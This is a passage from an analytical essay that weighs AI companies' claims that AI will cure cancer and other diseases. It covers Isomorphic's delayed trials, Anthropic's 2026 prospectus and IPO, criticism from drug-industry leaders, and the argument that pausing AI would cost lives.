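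A delay of a year or so is not unusual for a new drug. Isomorphic is about five years old, and the typical company in the survey by Haque and colleagues took 6.5 years to reach its first human trial. A company might also delay a trial for a good reason, such as finding a better molecule. The delay matters more as evidence about forecasting. Hassabis knew more than anyone outside the company about how close its drugs were to human testing, yet by mid-November his one-year forecast had overrun by more than ten months. His forecast for solving all disease covers many more steps, and he has much less control over most of them.

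Isomorphic can show investors technical progress. It reported in February 2026 that its newest system placed a small molecule correctly about half the time on the hardest cases, those least like anything in its training data, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, an earlier system. The drug companies that work with Isomorphic have been more careful with their money than its investors. Eli Lilly paid $45 million upfront and Novartis $37.5 million, and they will pay much larger sums only if the research reaches agreed milestones, as is normal in the industry.

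Investors have sometimes lost patience. *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* (Estiri, 2026) describes the merger that Recursion and Exscientia agreed to in August 2024, after a 78.7% collapse in valuation. The two companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars without producing an approved drug. Estiri considers the whole field overvalued. That may be right, but the lack of an approved drug so soon is weak evidence for it.

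### Where the money comes from and where it goes

No AI company yet earns money by selling a cure it discovered. Alphabet, which owns Isomorphic, makes most of its money from advertising. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* explains that Anthropic has concentrated on business customers and on tools such as Claude Code, which writes software. The promise to cure disease is therefore aimed less at today's customers than at investors, politicians and the public.

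Anthropic's finances became public in October 2026, when it filed the papers for its share sale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that revenue figure alongside a net loss of $80.7 billion. The loss came mostly from accounting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the company had to revalue some of its notes because its shares had risen, and puts its first-half cash flow at positive $3.9 billion. Third-quarter revenue alone was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter.

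Anthropic was growing so fast that it could probably have sold its shares without mentioning cancer. But in its prospectus, which Turner (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, the company said AI would greatly speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. It also said Claude had begun to make biological discoveries, including a "molecular machine" that might one day become a tool, "perhaps for gene editing".

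The prospectus is much more cautious than Amodei was in the video for the same sale, where he said that cancer and Alzheimer's would be gone within a decade. Investors can sue a company over false statements in its prospectus, which may explain the "potentially" and the "perhaps". The prospectus is a better guide than the video to the claims Anthropic is prepared to defend.

Anthropic's share sale came to about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The next day CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* presented curing disease as the company's plan for growth and profit. So the charge that the promise of cures helps to raise money is true of Anthropic, although nobody can tell how many shares the company sold because of it.

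In a passage that Turner quotes, Anthropic also warned investors that pursuing profit partly conflicts with spreading AI's benefits and guarding against its harms. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its work affects. This legal form allows the directors to spend money on an unprofitable disease but doesn't require them to.

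In July 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Science, a product for researchers, along with its own drug programme and grants for rare-disease research, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026). The drug programme is for diseases that large drug companies consider unprofitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. The table lists the publicly known sums that AI companies, their leaders and their foundations have committed, alongside Anthropic's spending plans for computing.

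| Commitment | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's foundation, pledge of October 2025 | $25 billion | Curing disease and protecting society from AI's risks, with no published split |
| Isomorphic, raised from investors since March 2025 | $7.7 billion | Designing drugs with AI |
| Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, pledge of 2016 | $3 billion over ten years | Helping to cure, prevent or manage all disease by 2100 |
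| Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology start-up, in April 2026 | About $400 million in shares, according to press reports | Drug research with AI |
| Anthropic's computing commitments | About $800 billion, by Mowshowitz's estimate | Training and running AI models |

Anthropic's computing commitments are more than 20 times everything else in the table put together, although the amounts cover different periods and some of the computing will be used for biology. Commitments of this size fit Amodei's theory that general intelligence will come first and cures will follow. They would also make sense for a company that cared only about selling software, so they can't show which motive is stronger.

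Amodei and his co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though not specifically to medicine. OpenAI's $25 billion is more than three years of the US National Cancer Institute's budget, so it would be an enormous sum for disease research if most of it went there and arrived soon.

The drug programme for unprofitable diseases may reveal more than its size suggests, because it addresses a problem that intelligence alone can't solve. In *F Cancer*, Marcus repeats Javorsky's example of tanespimycin, a cancer drug that was hard to make and had little time left on its patent, so further investment was hard to justify. A company that took on such drugs would be doing something the market does badly. It would also get good publicity at a time when people blame data centres for their electricity bills. In *AI giants lean into health care to stall public backlash*, Bettelheim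 (2026) describes the industry's whole turn to medicine as a bid for that kind of publicity.

### Critics who know the field

Some critics of the timetable use AI themselves and expect it to help. Vas Narasimhan, who runs Isomorphic's partner Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, told the *Financial Times* in November 2026 that AI would not cure cancer or Alzheimer's within five to ten years. According to *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות* (קאהאן, 2026), a report on the interview for the Israeli news site ynet, he said scientists understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body. They understand far more about language and computer code, he said, so AI can learn those better.

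Narasimhan also said that AI already saves Novartis up to two years of an early stage that usually takes four. Within a decade, he expects it to cut the whole development of a drug from 12 years to eight. He hopes the share of drugs that succeed after entering human trials will rise from 8% to 12%. If both happened, companies would get 50% more medicines from the same number of candidates, four years sooner. That would be a historic improvement after decades of Eroom's law, but far short of a century of progress in ten years.

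His criticism carries more weight because it goes against the interests of a company he helps to direct. pharmaphorum's *Novartis CEO joins board of "responsible" AI firm Anthropic* notes that he was appointed by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with no financial stake in the company. He isn't neutral, however, because Anthropic is setting up its own laboratories and buying small biotechnology companies, so it may one day compete with Novartis. The 5% is also a figure of speech, since nobody can count what remains unknown. Doctors have also often cured diseases they barely understood.

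David Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, made a more technical objection in a podcast interview early in 2026. He said that general language models were "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry because they had learned from human language (Angelo, 2026, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*). He said that predicting a protein's structure was one of perhaps a thousand kinds of problem in drug discovery, and he expected more from narrow models that each learn one kind of prediction.

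In the protein design test that Anthropic published later, in August, a general model planned the work and chose among specialised programs, most of which had been trained on biological data. The result supports Ricks's view that narrow models are necessary, but it also shows that a general model can use them well. It gives less reason to doubt his figure of one in a thousand, because binding is only one of many properties a medicine needs.

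Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex, which makes Casgevy, called the forecasts "complete BS". Leiden said that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI firms and that none had independently produced a viable drug. This is useful evidence about what those firms were offering, though few drugs of any kind come from one company or one tool working alone.

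Eric Topol, a cardiologist who has written for years about AI in medicine, considers himself a "superfan" of Hassabis, according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. In his own writing, Topol puts much of his hope for AI in diagnosis. Topol (2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable nearly 800,000 Americans a year, and sees real progress in AI that reads medical images. If such software prevented a tenth of those errors, it would spare nearly 80,000 people a year from death or permanent disability without requiring any new drugs.

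In a September opinion piece for *Time*, *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (Huffington, 2026), Arianna Huffington wrote that the predictions of curing all diseases are overblown and oversimplified. She is hardly hostile to the industry, since in 2024 she helped launch an AI health-coaching company with money from OpenAI's start-up fund.

### How the companies reply

Amodei replies mainly by conceding the point about results. In his August post, which Willison reproduced, he called the lack of delivered benefits "totally on us" and said that people should criticise that instead of messaging. He also rejected the "glitzy marketing campaign" that some people had urged on Anthropic.

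Three months later, Amodei told investors on video that AI would eliminate cancer. In a speech on the day the shares began trading, he called progress against disease too slow and said that powerful AI, working with people, could fit 100 years of progress into a decade. He may see no conflict with the August post, because he has made the same forecast since 2024. But someone who took that post as a promise to wait for results before making claims would have reason to feel misled.

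Amodei anticipated the charge of marketing in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he wrote that he usually says little about AI's benefits because companies that talk about them can sound like propagandists. The essay's limits and caveats are evidence of his sincerity, but shorter versions of the claim, such as videos and headlines, tend to omit them.

The broader defence is that technologists look further ahead than drug companies do. On this view, Narasimhan and Ricks judge AI by what it does in their laboratories now, while Amodei forecasts what much more capable systems will do. That is a fair reply to Leiden's point about 50 AI firms, but a weaker one to Narasimhan, whose figures are also a forecast for the next ten years and who allows for AI getting better.

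### Whether slowing AI would cost lives

Supporters of AI also use the promise in politics. In September 2026, during a public debate about AI safety, they argued that slowing the most advanced models would delay life-saving medicines. Primack and Rychlewski answered that rhetoric is no substitute for results. That doesn't refute the argument, which is about medicines that don't exist yet.

Cancer kills about 188,000 people a week, or nearly ten million a year. Suppose AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a one-year pause would delay this by a year. The pause would then lead to nearly a million additional deaths. Supporters of a pause should take that possibility seriously.

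The figure holds only if the pause delays medicines by as long as it delays models. That is unlikely, because trials, laboratory work and missing data already account for much of the time it takes to develop a medicine. During a pause, researchers could keep using existing models and collect data that later models would need. The rules might also exempt specialised tools such as AlphaFold. If only a fifth of the benefit depended on having more advanced models on time, the estimate would fall to about 200,000 lives lost, which is still a great many.

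The argument also leaves out the main reason people want to slow AI down, which is the fear that very capable systems could cause a catastrophe, possibly one that kills everybody. With about eight billion people alive, a pause that led to a million deaths would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than one in 8,000. Nobody can measure a risk that finely. A pause might even increase the danger, if careful companies stopped and careless ones carried on. Deciding whether to pause therefore requires some estimate of these risks as well as a count of cancer deaths.

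Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a genetic mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer. Transformer quotes her reply to the argument: "I will wait a little longer for a cure". She would accept the wait even if it meant losing her fertility, so that society could approach AI more carefully and keep "the things that make cancer worth curing".

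Pierson's answer shows that the people on whose behalf the argument is made don't all agree with it. She disagrees even though she accepts that AI may bring a cure sooner. But she can choose only for herself. Someone with advanced cancer may not be able to wait a little longer, and might reasonably choose the other way.

Lives lost to delay count equally, whatever causes the delay. The ten-year wait for a medicine in poor countries, or a shortage of money for trials, can kill as many people as a pause in AI. A company that cares about deaths from delay should be as eager to fix those problems as it is to avoid regulation of its own products.

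Executives have also asked governments to loosen the rules for medicines. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did so in a manifesto in August 2026, two months after Amodei's essay on policy. Self-interest explains this less well, because faster drug approval wouldn't relax any rule about AI. Anthropic and Isomorphic would still benefit as drug developers. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would also slow its most advanced work if the whole industry did the same, but not alone.

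At the White House in January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, one of the companies involved, made the extravagant claim that the project could lead to a cancer vaccine designed in just 48 hours. Moderna's trials of intismeran in melanoma have taken years, which suggests that designing a cancer vaccine is much quicker than testing it.

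### What the public thinks

American opinion of AI worsened in 2026, even as more people used it. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) summarises surveys by three organisations. The survey questions below are paraphrased.

| Pollster | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Does AI do more harm than good? | Nearly half of adults under 30 said more harm, up sharply in a year |
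| Pew | Is AI advancing too fast? | Most Americans said yes |
| Pew | Will AI's impact over the next 20 years be positive? | Only a small minority expected it to be, on balance |
| Quinnipiac | How often can you trust information from AI? | More than three-quarters said rarely or only sometimes |

Gallup and Pew have usually let people say that AI does equal amounts of good and harm, so someone who doesn't expect a positive impact may expect a mixed one. The Quinnipiac question is about whether AI's answers are reliable, not whether its makers are honest. A person could distrust a chatbot's advice and still believe that AI will help cure cancer.

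None of these questions is about cures, so the polls don't show whether most people find the cancer promise deceptive, as Amodei claims, or why people distrust AI. Amodei blames broken promises and an older distrust of institutions. Gioino blames Amodei's constant talk of safety, and points out that airlines learned to keep the word out of their advertising because it made passengers think of crashes. Researchers could test both explanations by randomly assigning people to see a message about cures, one about safety or none, and then asking how much they trust AI companies.

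Disappointment could also hurt research. Jory Bell, who invests in biology companies that use AI, told Transformer that firms which raise millions or billions on a promise to cure all disease may be "poisoning the well" for others. If the cures don't come, investors may stop funding modest projects as well as grand ones.

### Telling a forecast from a sales line

A sincere forecaster can name a date and accept being wrong. Amodei's latest promise has a deadline of late 2036, but it can be judged sooner. Trials of cancer drugs take almost 12 years on average. At that pace, a drug approved by 2036 would have to be in human trials already. Even if AI halved the time, the drugs that are supposed to eliminate cancer would have to enter trials by the end of 2030. If there are not many unusually effective candidates by then, the forecast will almost certainly fail. Altman's claim has no date, and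 adding one would make it testable.

Money is better evidence of a speaker's belief when the speaker would lose it by being wrong. The billions invested in Isomorphic show that its investors think the company might succeed, but much of that money isn't Hassabis's, so it says less about his own belief. A promise to sell future cures cheaply is even weaker evidence, since someone who expected no cures could make it without expecting to lose anything. Building a laboratory or paying for trials of an unprofitable drug is better evidence because it takes money now, whether or not the drug works. OpenAI's foundation could strengthen its pledge by publishing how much it will spend on disease each year.

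A company that wants to learn whether its methods work has a reason to publish its failures. Anthropic released the 966 protein designs that didn't bind, while IBM kept Watson's faults private. Failures in human trials are more embarrassing to disclose, but disclosing them is also more useful. Sumitomo and Exscientia never explained in any detail why DSP-1181 fell short, so other researchers learned almost nothing from it. If Isomorphic's first drug fails, the company will also have to choose whether to explain why.
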